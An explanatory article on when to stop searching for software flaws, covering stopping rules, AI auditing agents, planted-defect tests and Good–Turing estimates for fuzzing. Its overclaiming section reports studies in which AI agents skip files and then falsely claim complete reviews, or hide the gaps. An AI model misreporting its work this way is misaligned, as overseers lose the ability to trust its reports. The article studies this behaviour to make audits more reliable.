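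Ross proved that stopping is never optimal while this inequality holds, but stopping may also be a mistake when it fails. In one of Ross's examples, an object has a 0.4 chance of being in the first of two boxes, where a look always finds it, and a 0.6 chance of being in the second, where a look finds it 65% of the time. Each look costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. The first look has an expected return of only 40 in the first box or 39 in the second, so under the one-step rule the searcher stops at once. Yet if the searcher opens the first box and finds it empty, the object must be in the second, where each look has an expected return of 65. A searcher who opens the first box and then keeps trying the second gains about 4 on average, because the first look shows where to look next. An investigator who knows that a break-in came through one of two systems is in much the same position.

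*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on optimal stopping, gives the condition under which a searcher needs to look only one step ahead. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage, whatever the searcher then observed. The one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a fixed limit on the number of steps. Without a limit, it is optimal under an additional technical condition, which holds when the possible loss has a finite average and the total cost of searching is the sum of the costs of each step.

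A search for a single flaw that may not exist is monotone if each clean scan lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. Searches with independent scans are monotone because the residual probability falls while the sensitivity stays constant, and with the Beta distribution both fall. A search may not be monotone if the agent learns how the code fits together during its first scan and is better at detecting the flaw on its second.

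The chapter's proofreading example has several targets. The number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution with a known average λ, and each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability p. The reader should stop after n readings if λp(1 − p)^n is no more than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint. With 10 misprints expected, a 50% chance of catching each, $50 per reading and $1,000 per missed misprint, the rule gives seven readings. That number doesn't depend on how many misprints the reader finds, because under the Poisson assumption the number already caught gives no information about the number left.

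Finding one bug often leads to others, as when the discovery of one file-descriptor leak in `less` led to several more. If a scan that finds many flaws raises the number expected from the next scan, the problem is no longer monotone. The one-step rule is still a safe reason to continue, but using it to decide when to stop may end the search too early. Looking further ahead can help. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (Chew, 1973) showed that for a search among m places, looking m steps ahead gives the optimal stopping rule if the penalty satisfies a certain limit. In 1984, Iida noted that nobody had found an explicit optimal policy for the general problem, even with two places.

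Blackwell's rule for choosing where to look assumes that misses are independent, so correlated misses undermine it too. *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities* (Hall, 1976) treats the chance of overlooking the object as random and gives conditions under which a similar rule still minimises the expected cost.

### Fifty dollars a scan

Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that will cost $10,000 unless a scan finds it. Each scan costs $50 and has an average sensitivity of 0.5. The agent should keep scanning as long as the next scan has more than a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw, because the expected saving is then above $50.

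| Clean scans so far | Independent: residual probability | Independent: expected saving from next scan | Beta(0.5, 0.5): residual probability | Beta(0.5, 0.5): expected saving from next scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $500 | 10% | $500 |
| 1 | 5.3% | $263 | 5.3% | $132 |
| 2 | 2.7% | $135 | 4.0% | $67 |
| 3 | 1.4% | $68 | 3.4% | $42 |
| 4 | 0.7% | $34 | 2.9% | $29 |

With independent scans, the agent stops after four clean ones, when the probability that a flaw remains is about 0.7%. With correlated misses, modeled by the Beta distribution, it stops after three, when that probability is about 3.4%. Both stopping problems are monotone, so both decisions are optimal. The agent with correlated misses is therefore right to stop earlier, even though it is almost five times as likely to leave a flaw behind. Reaching 0.7% by repeating the same scan would take about 82 clean scans and cost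 $4,100.

An agent that wrongly assumes independence has an expected loss of only about $8, because it pays $50 for a fourth scan with an expected saving of $42. But it then reports a residual probability of 0.7% when the correct figure is 2.9%. A model of the detector can therefore lead to a sound decision about when to stop and still be much too inaccurate to support a claim that the search is complete.

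The agent should decide separately whether to claim that no such flaw remains. Suppose the client would pay $500 for that claim, but a false claim would add $40,000 to the loss because the client would drop its other safeguards. The agent should make the claim only if the residual probability is below 500/40,000, or 1.25%. If the scans are independent, four clean scans meet that standard, though the agent should run two more before making the claim because so much more is at stake. Under the Beta distribution, it would need 25 clean scans. The 22 scans beyond the third would cost $1,100, and the expected loss from a false claim would still be almost as large as the $500 payment. In that case, the agent should stop after three scans and report its results without the claim.

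*Sequential Search and Detection* (Pollock, 1964) makes this distinction part of the search. At each step, the searcher can declare the target present, declare it absent or take another measurement. The model assigns a penalty to each measurement and a separate penalty to each kind of wrong declaration. A measurement can also miss a target, or noise can look like one.

### The cost of false alarms

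The $50 in the example covers only the scan, not the work of checking what it reports. Suppose each scan produces one new false alarm on average, and a reviewer paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to dismiss it. Each scan then costs $100 in total. A scan counts as clean if the reviewer finds no real flaw in its report. The agent should now stop after three clean scans if scans are independent, with 1.4% left, and after two under the Beta distribution, with 4.0% left.

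Reviewing findings can easily cost more than scanning. Neef and colleagues' 360 reports contained over 1,600 findings, too many for the team to validate thoroughly. In HoF-Bench, reviewers would have had to read 3.4 deduplicated findings for each CVE rediscovered, or 4.1 when the models wrote briefings first. The researchers did not judge findings that matched no CVE in the benchmark, so some of these may be real flaws. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that many specialised detectors had high false discovery rates on real projects. General-purpose agents gave fewer warnings, but some of those were also false.

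A detector raises more false alarms per real flaw when flaws are rare. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* tested models on a roughly even mix of vulnerable and harmless code. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless ones, while Codex 5.3 caught 82% and wrongly flagged 15%. If the same rates held in a program where one function in a hundred was vulnerable, Opus would raise about 39 false alarms for each real flaw it caught, and Codex about 18. Opus would be the better choice only if missing a flaw were much worse than having to review a few dozen false alarms.

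Rerunning a detector can also produce new false alarms faster than it finds new flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran several configurations of Claude five times on small JavaScript programs and compared their reports with those of a conventional scanner. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, 61.7% of the reports that did not match the scanner's appeared in only one of the five runs. The reports that did match were more consistent, and even the noisier Sonnet configurations repeated 29 of 36 in every run. A report can be correct even if the scanner did not make it, so some of the one-off reports may have identified real flaws.

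This suggests keeping only the findings that recur, which would spare the reviewer much of the work but lower sensitivity. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a CVE, it did so in only one, two or three of its four passes 62% of the time. A rule that required all four passes to agree would have discarded those detections. An agent that uses such a filter should measure its sensitivity on the filtered findings, because the client never sees a flaw that the filter removes.

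## An audit that stopped after one clean pass

Auditors often keep repairing and re-auditing a system until a pass finds nothing, then stop. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Elias Calboreanu describes an audit of AEGIS that ended this way. AEGIS uses seven Claude agents to work through a backlog of more than 2,100 software tickets. Each agent follows its own file of written instructions, and an eighth file holds rules that all seven share. The files total about 7,152 lines. The agents pass data to one another, so a change to one file can make several others wrong.

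Over about five weeks in April and May 2026, Claude subagents checked the files for seven kinds of inconsistency, such as outdated version numbers, mismatched field names and passages that contradict each other. Defects were repaired after each round. Over nine rounds, the subagents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in all, and the audit ended after the first round with none.

### Why the counts rose and fell

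With an unchanging detector and perfect repairs, the counts would have tended to fall. They rose three times, partly because the detector changed.

| Round | Files an agent read together | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that reads one file at a time cannot see that two files disagree. All five mismatches in the data that the AEGIS agents exchange turned up in round 4 or later. In the mismatch found in round 8, the third agent wrote a field called priority_score while the fourth looked for one called fix_priority. The fourth agent could have sorted nothing, with no error message. The audit instructions also grew between rounds, so later rounds checked for things that earlier ones had not.

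Repairs caused some defects too. In round 5, removing an outdated setting from one file made an entry in its change log wrong, and round 6 caught that. Chance may also explain some of the variation. Calboreanu did not repeat any round on the same files, so the data cannot separate the effect of a larger scope from chance.

A trend test on the nine counts shows a significant decline (p = 0.008), but it wrongly treats the rounds as independent draws from one process. Only the last four rounds had the same scope, and they are less reassuring than the full series. Round 6 found one defect, and rounds 7 and 8 found five more. Unless the latest repairs had created some of those five, at least six defects were present in round 6, and it found only one. If each of six defects had a one-in-six chance of discovery, a pass would find none of them about a third of the time. Two passes in which the auditor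 read all eight files had apparently missed the field-name mismatch.

### One clean pass or two

The audit stopped at round 9 because AEGIS was in production and another full pass would have been expensive. For future audits, Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two consecutive clean passes. A model's output varies, so one clean pass may be luck, and an audit can also oscillate, with one repair causing the next defect.

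Suppose m defects remain and each pass independently finds each of them with probability d. A pass is then clean with probability (1 − d)^m, and two consecutive passes are both clean with probability (1 − d)^(2m).

| Defects remaining | d = 0.3, one pass clean | d = 0.3, two passes clean | d = 0.8, one pass clean | d = 0.8, two passes clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 49% | 24% | 4% | 0.2% |
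| 5 | 17% | 3% | 0.03% | below 0.001% |

These figures make both rules look safer than they are, because an audit that repeats until it meets its rule gets many chances to stop too early. With five defects at the start, a d of 0.3 and perfect repairs, an audit that ends at its first clean pass will leave at least one defect behind 85% of the time. Requiring two clean passes in a row lowers that to 57%. Most of the risk comes near the end, since a pass misses a single remaining defect 70% of the time. With a d of 0.8, the figures are 11% for one clean pass and 2% for two.

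The second pass is therefore worth running, but the strength of its evidence depends on the sensitivity, d, which neither rule measures. If d is 0.3, bringing the chance of missing one last defect below 5% takes nine clean passes in a row when the passes are independent, and more when their misses are correlated.

A second pass by the same detector cannot reveal a defect that the detector always misses or that its checklist doesn't cover. In the AEGIS audit, Claude had also written the instructions it was checking, so it may have overlooked the same problems when writing and when auditing. The audit did not test whether the pipeline worked, so a clean pass could show only that the files agreed with one another on the points in the checklist.

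### Five planted defects and four vendors

To test for shared blind spots, Calboreanu wrote an imitation of the AEGIS files, about 114 lines across four files, and planted five defects in it. Models from four companies each audited it three times using the final checklist, without being told what the defects were.

| Model | Planted defects found, by run | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5 in all three runs | nothing |
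| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 5 in all three runs | nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5 in two runs, 4 in one | a field-name mismatch between files, once |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 4 in all three runs | an outdated reference to the ticket system, every time |

Together the models found all five defects. The two misses were different defects, which is some evidence that auditing with models from several vendors catches defects that a single model would miss. Grok's result also shows how the two-pass rule can fail. If the outdated reference had been the only defect left, Grok would probably have returned two clean passes and then a third, because it apparently ran at temperature zero, which made its three runs nearly identical.

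The test is much weaker evidence about the 7,152 lines of the real system. Across all 12 runs, the models made 56 of 60 possible detections, or 93%. A detector that good would have been very unlikely to find only one of the six defects in round 6. The imitation is about a sixtieth as long as the real files and has about six times as many defects per line, so its defects were probably much easier to find. It also could not include a kind of defect its author had never noticed.

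### Other rules for ending the loop

*Adversarial Review* (2026) has a stricter rule for a single pass. A reviewer must find no flaws on its first reading, and a critic must agree immediately. If either has to reconsider, the agent edits the work and a new review begins. The rule's reliability depends on how likely the critic is to notice what the reviewer overlooked, though the instructions describe it as a guarantee of quality.

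Some rules stop an agent when its output stops changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies one to a loop in which one model writes and another criticises. The loop ends when the draft's meaning has barely changed for a set number of consecutive rounds and its quality score has stopped improving. An audit report can also stop changing because the auditor keeps missing the same things, so stability would be weak evidence that the audit is complete.

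Many tools cap the number of rounds. According to *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), developers use the cap to prevent endless cycles in which one repair introduces another fault, and they usually choose the number arbitrarily.

Shafique and colleagues combined the two approaches in the security audits of their rewritten Linux utilities. An audit ended when a round reported no defect of high or medium severity, or after 20 rounds. Every repaired program first went back through the check against its documentation, in case the repair had broken something. The smallest programs needed one or two security rounds, and `make` needed 14. Repeated checks could still miss the same defect every time. In `less`, four rounds of the documentation audit missed 11 command-line options that the program accepted and then ignored. The program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests, some of which checked only that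 it accepted an option.

### When the agent decides for itself

The agent often decides when the audit is over. The prompt in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a study of AI vulnerability hunting, lets the agent finish when its budget runs out or when it believes no other vulnerabilities remain. The second condition makes stopping depend on a claim of completeness. An agent may have good reason to stop because another scan isn't worth running, but it can meet this condition only by also concluding that nothing is left.

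In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far such conclusions can be trusted. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and planted one to four defects in each task. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They then compared each agent's final report with its record of tool calls, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

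In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. At those rates, if a particular defect had a 50% chance of being present before the audit, a clean report would lower that chance to 37% if it came from the first group and 24% if it came from the second. The groups differed in their mix of models and tasks, so unread files may not explain the whole difference.

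The rates in ordinary work may be lower, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files opened, but in most of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agents hid that fact. An operator can take the list of opened files from the tool log instead of relying on the agent's account. This is only a minimum check, because 18% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

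An agent can also stop early because it misreads a tool's output. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, the search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in their documentation. Some agents received five calendar events, assumed there were no more, and answered from those. The same mistake in a code search would leave part of the program unexamined without the agent knowing.

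### Agents that carry on too long

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that continue after their own results show they cannot succeed. They took 102 tasks from ten Python repositories, in which the agent had to fix a described bug, and interfered with the environment in 12 ways. Six made the repair impossible without outside help, for instance by making the source files read-only. Three prevented testing, two were temporary faults that cleared on a retry, and in the last, the bug was already gone.

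Each agent had 80 steps. For the faults that did not clear by themselves, fixed rules defined when the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. With read-only source files, for example, this was when an edit had been refused and the agent had then seen evidence that it lacked the authority to change the permissions. The researchers ran eight models both with and without a tool for handing the task to a human, for a total of 19,371 runs.

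For the six barriers that needed outside help, 98.6% of the runs without the handover tool gathered enough evidence, on average by about the eighth step. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up all 80 steps. With the tool, the average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up all their steps fell to 6.7%. The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 90% of its runs without the tool. The tool also led ten runs to hand over a task prematurely because of a fault that lasted only two calls.

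Most of these tasks are not much like an audit, because a refused edit is a definite signal, while a search that finds nothing only makes it less likely that any targets remain. The missing-bug condition comes closest, since the right response was to check the reported behaviour, say that the bug was not there and leave the code alone. Only 10.7% of the runs ended that way, or 11.5% when the agent had the handover tool, which was intended for infrastructure problems. Yet in about 84% of the runs without the tool, the agent had successfully run code related to the reported bug before changing anything. Chen and colleagues counted this as enough evidence that the bug was absent.

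Even this condition is easier than an audit in one way, because a single test can settle whether one named bug is present. It is also harder, because the agent is told that the bug exists and has to contradict that claim. The results show that agents often fail to act on strong evidence that a bug is absent, but not how an agent would weigh five clean scans of a program that could contain any kind of bug.

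Telling an agent more about when to stop has had mixed results. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined agents whose searches kept returning useless results. When the prompt gave them permission to stop, they stopped indiscriminately, and when it stated a budget, they stopped at the deadline. Even when the prompt spelled out the stopping rule, their decisions only partly followed the evidence. This is a reason to have the program that runs the agent count the scans and apply the rule.

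The agent can still give that program an estimate to use. *SeekerGym* (2026) asks agents what share of the relevant passages they have retrieved, then corrects their bias using cases where the true share is known. An auditor could do the same with planted defects, but the correction would hold only for real defects that resemble the planted ones.

### Stating what a clean verdict assumes

An agent that suspects a bug can run the program to confirm it, but when it judges a piece of code to be safe, it usually moves on without testing that judgement. Luo, Zafar and colleagues argue in *CODE-AUGUR* (2026) that this makes a clean audit hard to trust, because a reader cannot tell whether the code is sound or the agent made a mistaken assumption about it. Their system, Code-Augur, makes the agent write down the assumption behind each judgement of safety and then tries to break that assumption.

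One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. The library has a function that checks a pixel format against a colour space, and an agent reading the code would conclude that the two must have the same number of channels. But a wildcard setting skips the comparison. A crafted file can declare 13 channels where the colour space has one, and a later function then reads past the end of a four-byte buffer.

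Code-Augur can write the agent's assumption into the source code as an assertion, a line that raises an alarm if the two channel counts differ. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, then searches for one that triggers the alarm. If it finds one, the agent investigates whether the code has a bug or the assumption was wrong. If the assumption was wrong, the agent corrects it and the fuzzer tries again. The mismatch arises well before the faulty read, so the fuzzer can reach it more easily than the crash.

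Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on two sets of known vulnerabilities, one from a US government competition and the other from recent public disclosures. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Code-Augur | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Competition set: known vulnerabilities found | 33 of 39 | 32 of 39 |
| Competition set: other bugs found | 26 | 12 |
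| Recent disclosures: known vulnerabilities found | 8 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Recent disclosures: other bugs found | 50 | 26 |

Code-Augur was no better than Claude Code at finding the known vulnerabilities, but it found about twice as many other bugs. Broken assertions led directly to 45 of its 117 finds. Both systems could spend up to four hours and $100 on each task, but Code-Augur spent $45 on average and Claude Code $16. Some of the advantage may come from extra effort, and the experiment did not test whether three runs of Claude Code would have found as many bugs.

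Assumptions written as assertions remain useful after the audit. In gpsd, a program that reads satellite-navigation receivers, Code-Augur recorded the assumption that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that stores them. The developers had corrected one place that used this number after an earlier bug report, but the assertion still failed on the corrected version because other code continued to store numbers that were too large. Over the next four months, the developers fixed the rest and learned that the limit of 184 was itself wrong, because one type of receiver can legitimately report 230 satellites.

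An auditor who finds no bugs in the Little CMS function should therefore report that the function is safe if the two channel counts match, and how long a fuzzer has tried to make them differ. A reader can then challenge the assumption or test it for longer. The AEGIS audit could have stated that every field an agent reads is written by another agent. A short script could have checked this after each repair, without depending on a model to notice the mismatch.

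This method covers only the assumptions that the agent knows it is making and writes down. Code-Augur still missed 16 of the 24 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A surviving assertion also means only that a search found nothing, so its value as evidence depends on how likely the fuzzer was to break a false assertion. Code-Augur has no rule for stopping after a clean pass and keeps searching until its budget runs out.

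## Fuzz testing and the chance that the next test finds something new

Code-Augur uses a fuzzer for part of its search. People ran fuzzers for years before AI agents did, and they also had trouble knowing when to stop. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer for an image library might start from a few valid picture files, flip bits or delete blocks at random, and run the library on each damaged file. Operators often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which makes a program crash when it misuses memory, to reveal errors that would otherwise have no visible effect.

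A long fuzzing run, or campaign, may end without a single crash. Before 2018, operators had no sound way to judge what that result meant or whether the campaign was worth running for another week. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes the waste this caused at OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz ran about 10 trillion inputs a day and gave each of more than 50 projects roughly the same time, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days.

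The time since a fuzzer last found something new is an unreliable guide to whether the next test will. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), on the image library libjpeg-turbo and counted paths, the routes that inputs take through the program's code. The latest new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours and 31 seconds old after 24 hours, even though new paths had by then become about ten times rarer. An estimate based on the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within a minute. Ending an audit at its first clean pass has a similar weakness, because the decision depends heavily on the latest result.

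### Tests as samples, behaviours as species

An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest catches some species hundreds of times and others once, and wants to know how much the traps have missed. Böhme treats fuzzing as the same problem. Each test input corresponds to an insect, and all the inputs the fuzzer can generate correspond to the forest. The operator chooses what counts as a species, such as a path or a bug. The *missing mass*, which Böhme calls the discovery probability, is the probability that the next test belongs to a species not yet seen.

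The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass needs only two numbers:

missing mass ≈ species seen exactly once / number of tests

A species seen exactly once is called a singleton. The test that found it would have found something new even if it had been run after all the others. The number of singletons divided by the number of tests is the share of tests for which this is true, so it is a good guide to whether one more test would find something new.

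*Magic of Statistics for Software Testing* (Lee, 2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose each test independently produces species i with probability pᵢ. After n tests, that species is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all species. The species has appeared exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by n, so its expected value is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. This equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 tests, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

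Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while breaking German naval Enigma messages. Part of each key was a group of three letters from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group the codebreakers had not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version. In 2,000 messages, 802 groups appeared exactly once, and dividing 802 by 2,000 gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message uses a new group. When the simulation drew another 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

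### A small campaign with no crashes

Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 inputs, none of which crashes the program. They follow eight paths:

| Path | Inputs that followed it |
|---|---|
| A | 700 |
| B | 250 |
| C | 43 |
| D, E | 2 each |
| F, G, H | 1 each |

If the operator counts only bugs as species, there are no singletons and the estimate is 0/1,000, or zero. It would also have been zero after ten inputs, so it does not distinguish a long campaign from a short one.

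Böhme solves this by counting paths as well. There are three singletons, so the estimated chance that the next input does something new is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The operator should expect to run about 333 more inputs before finding another path. Böhme defines a species as a path together with whether the program crashed, so a first crash would always be a new species, even on path A. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore cannot exceed the missing mass, which the operator estimates at 0.3%.

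This estimate can also fall to zero. If another 1,000 inputs reached paths F, G and H again and found no new paths, there would be no singletons left, but a ninth path might still exist. The operator would then need a bound based on the number of tests, like the one auditors use when a sample of log entries contains no incidents.

The libjpeg-turbo campaign had no crashes either, but it was large enough for the estimate to be informative:

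| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

Böhme suggests that the operator should probably continue fuzzing at 12 hours and stop at 24. AFL ran for a week and tested 973 million inputs without finding a crash. Böhme estimates that it had found about 98% of the reachable paths after the first day and 99.7% by the end of the week.

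### Fuzzers that learn from their finds

The derivation assumes that the chance of producing each species stays the same throughout the campaign. This is roughly true of a blackbox fuzzer, which keeps altering the same starting files, or seeds. AFL and most other widely used fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which monitor the code each input reaches and save any input that reaches new code as another seed.

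Böhme (2023) illustrated the value of a good seed with a program that fails only on the input "bad!". A fuzzer that generates all four characters at random needs about four billion attempts on average. A fuzzer that starts from the seed "bad?" and changes one random character at a time has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the last character and a 1 in 256 chance of replacing it correctly, so it needs about 1,000 attempts on average.

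A greybox fuzzer can find that seed itself. Suppose the program checks the characters from left to right, so that each correct one lets the input reach new code. The fuzzer saves an input beginning with "b", then one beginning with "ba", and so on. No single change can produce "bad!" until the first three characters are right, but once the fuzzer has saved "bad?", about one in 1,000 changes to that seed will. The chance of triggering the bug therefore rises during the campaign, an effect researchers call adaptive bias.

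The Good–Turing estimate responds slowly to such a change because it averages over the whole campaign. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and has ten singletons, so the estimate is 10 in a million. It then finds and saves a new seed, and makes half of its next inputs by altering that seed. If one in 1,000 of these altered copies follows a new path, the chance that the next input finds something new is now about 500 in a million. But the seed adds only one singleton, so the estimate rises only to 11 in a million.

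Saving inputs that find something new also removes singletons. Many altered copies of a saved input follow the same path as the original. A path that would otherwise have been visited only once soon has dozens of visits and no longer counts as a singleton, even though all those visits depended on one lucky test.

Both effects make the estimate too low, which leads operators to stop too early. In 2018, Böhme tested the method with AFL on six programs, running ten 100-hour campaigns on each, and found it reasonably accurate despite the adaptive bias. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported experiments with another greybox fuzzer, LibFuzzer, in which the standard estimators substantially understated the risk. An operator who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer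 for the actual risk to reach that level.

The researchers proposed two kinds of corrected estimator, called reset and mean local. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports that the mean local version of Good–Turing almost never underestimated the true discovery probability and varied least between campaigns. Liyanage describes these corrections as practical fixes based on intuition about how the bias arises, without a full statistical justification. The same work showed that, under realistic assumptions, adaptive bias shrinks as a campaign goes on.

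Liyanage, Lee and colleagues later proposed a correction meant to restore the conditions that the estimate assumes (*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2024). They take a stretch of the campaign during which the fuzzer's behaviour changed little and shuffle the order of its tests. The shuffled record resembles a short blackbox campaign with constant probabilities, so the usual estimate applies. They repeat this for many stretches and fit a line to the results to predict how fast the fuzzer will reach new code. Longer stretches contain more data but also more adaptive bias. On four of the five programs tested, the predictions had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method from ecology.

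Fresh runs of the same AI auditing agent with the same prompt are like blackbox fuzz tests, because no run affects the next. An agent that reads its earlier reports and looks for similar bugs is more like a greybox fuzzer. Its chance of finding a particular bug may rise after it finds a related one, and an estimate of the chance that the next scan finds something new may be too low if it is based on all the agent's scans.

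### When one test finds several things

The estimate can also be far too high. An input follows only one path but runs many blocks of code, and some operators count those blocks as species. Dividing the number of singletons by the number of tests then estimates how many new blocks the next test will reach, which can be more than one.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program with a rarely used section of about 1,000 blocks. After 99 tests there are four singletons, so the estimated probability that the next test finds something new is 0.04. The hundredth test enters the rare section, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The blocks are not found independently, since a test that reaches one of them will usually reach the rest.

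Their solution replaces the number of singletons with the number of tests that contain at least one. In the example, three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was one-fifth that of Good–Turing. An operator who stopped at a chosen level of risk would have wasted about seven times as much testing time with Good–Turing as with the new method. With greybox fuzzers, the new method reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

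The same adjustment would suit an auditing agent, because bugs often come in groups. Suppose one scan out of five reports six related file leaks that no other scan reports, and the other four scans all report the same bugs. Dividing the six singletons by the five scans gives 6/5, which is too large to be a probability. Only one of the five scans reported any singletons, so counting scans instead gives 1/5, a usable estimate of the chance that a sixth scan will report something new.

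### Users in place of a fuzzer

A fuzzer may rarely trigger a bug that users encounter every day. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same ratio to users. Each user's encounter with a defect during beta testing, the trial period before release, counts as one observation, and each defect counts as a species. The number of defects encountered exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters, estimates the chance that the next encounter will involve a defect nobody has yet reported. This gives more weight to a fault on the sign-in screen than to ten faults in an obscure menu, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release the software.

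The paper presents the ratio as a conservative upper bound that overstates the risk to users. This is true only on average. The researchers simulated a program with 20 bugs, each equally likely to be the one a user meets:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
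| 100 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. Its average is 0.016 above the truth because, as Lee's derivation shows, it matches the missing mass one observation earlier. That margin is much smaller than the random error in a single sample, which is typically above 0.1. A developer who wanted to be 95% sure that the risk was below some level would need to add a much larger margin. The paper mentions inequalities that could provide this margin but does not apply them.

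The 89% in the last row makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. After 100 encounters, users had met all 20 bugs in about 89% of samples, so the true missing mass was zero and no estimate could have been too low. In the other samples, at least one bug was still unseen, and the next encounter had at least a 5% chance of revealing a new one. The estimate would have needed five singletons to reach 5%, but the average number was below one, so it was too low in almost all of these samples.

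The estimate also depends on what developers count. In the simulation, every user encounters exactly one bug, so counting users is the same as counting encounters. Suppose instead that 1,000 people try a program once each, 50 of them encounter one bug each, and ten of the bugs are each found by only one person. The chance that the next encounter involves a new bug is about 10/50, or 20%, but the chance that the next user encounters a new bug is about 10/1,000, or 1%.

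Public bug trackers do not provide suitable data, because people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects. Nearly every defect would be a singleton, and the estimate of missing mass would be close to 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash reports, which record every encounter. Estimating missing mass from repeated AI audits likewise requires keeping each scan's findings, because a merged list with the duplicates removed doesn't show which bugs only one scan found.

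Fixing bugs can also invalidate the estimate. Some defects hide others by stopping users before they reach them. The researchers argue that the estimate allows for this, because no more users can reach the hidden defects than reach the one hiding them. That works while the defect hiding the others is undiscovered. But if beta testers find a crash that stops 30% of them at the sign-in screen, and the developers repair it, users whom the crash would have stopped will go on to parts of the program that the testers may never have reached. The researchers say their estimate is valid only for the software as tested, so the developers would need new data after the repair.

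### What missing mass measures

Missing mass is the chance that the next test by the same sampler finds something new, which is very close to what the one-step stopping rule requires. The Good–Turing estimate gives this chance without a prior or planted targets, provided that the sampler does not change and enough tests have been run. If the species are paths, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, since most new paths do not contain one.

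The same missing mass can come from very different numbers of remaining bugs. A missing mass of one in a million could mean a single bug that one input in a million triggers, or 1,000 bugs that are each triggered by one input in a billion. Estimating the number of bugs requires further assumptions, such as those behind the capture-recapture methods that ecologists use to count animals. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, an estimate of this kind after 12 hours implied that about 1,430 reachable paths were still undiscovered. AFL found only about 450 more in the rest of the week.

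Missing mass also doesn't give an attacker's chance of finding a bug, because it is a chance per test and an attacker may run far more tests than the defender did. Böhme reported that OSS-Fuzz ran up to 200 billion inputs a day on one project. An attacker running that many would trigger a one-in-a-billion bug about 200 times a day.

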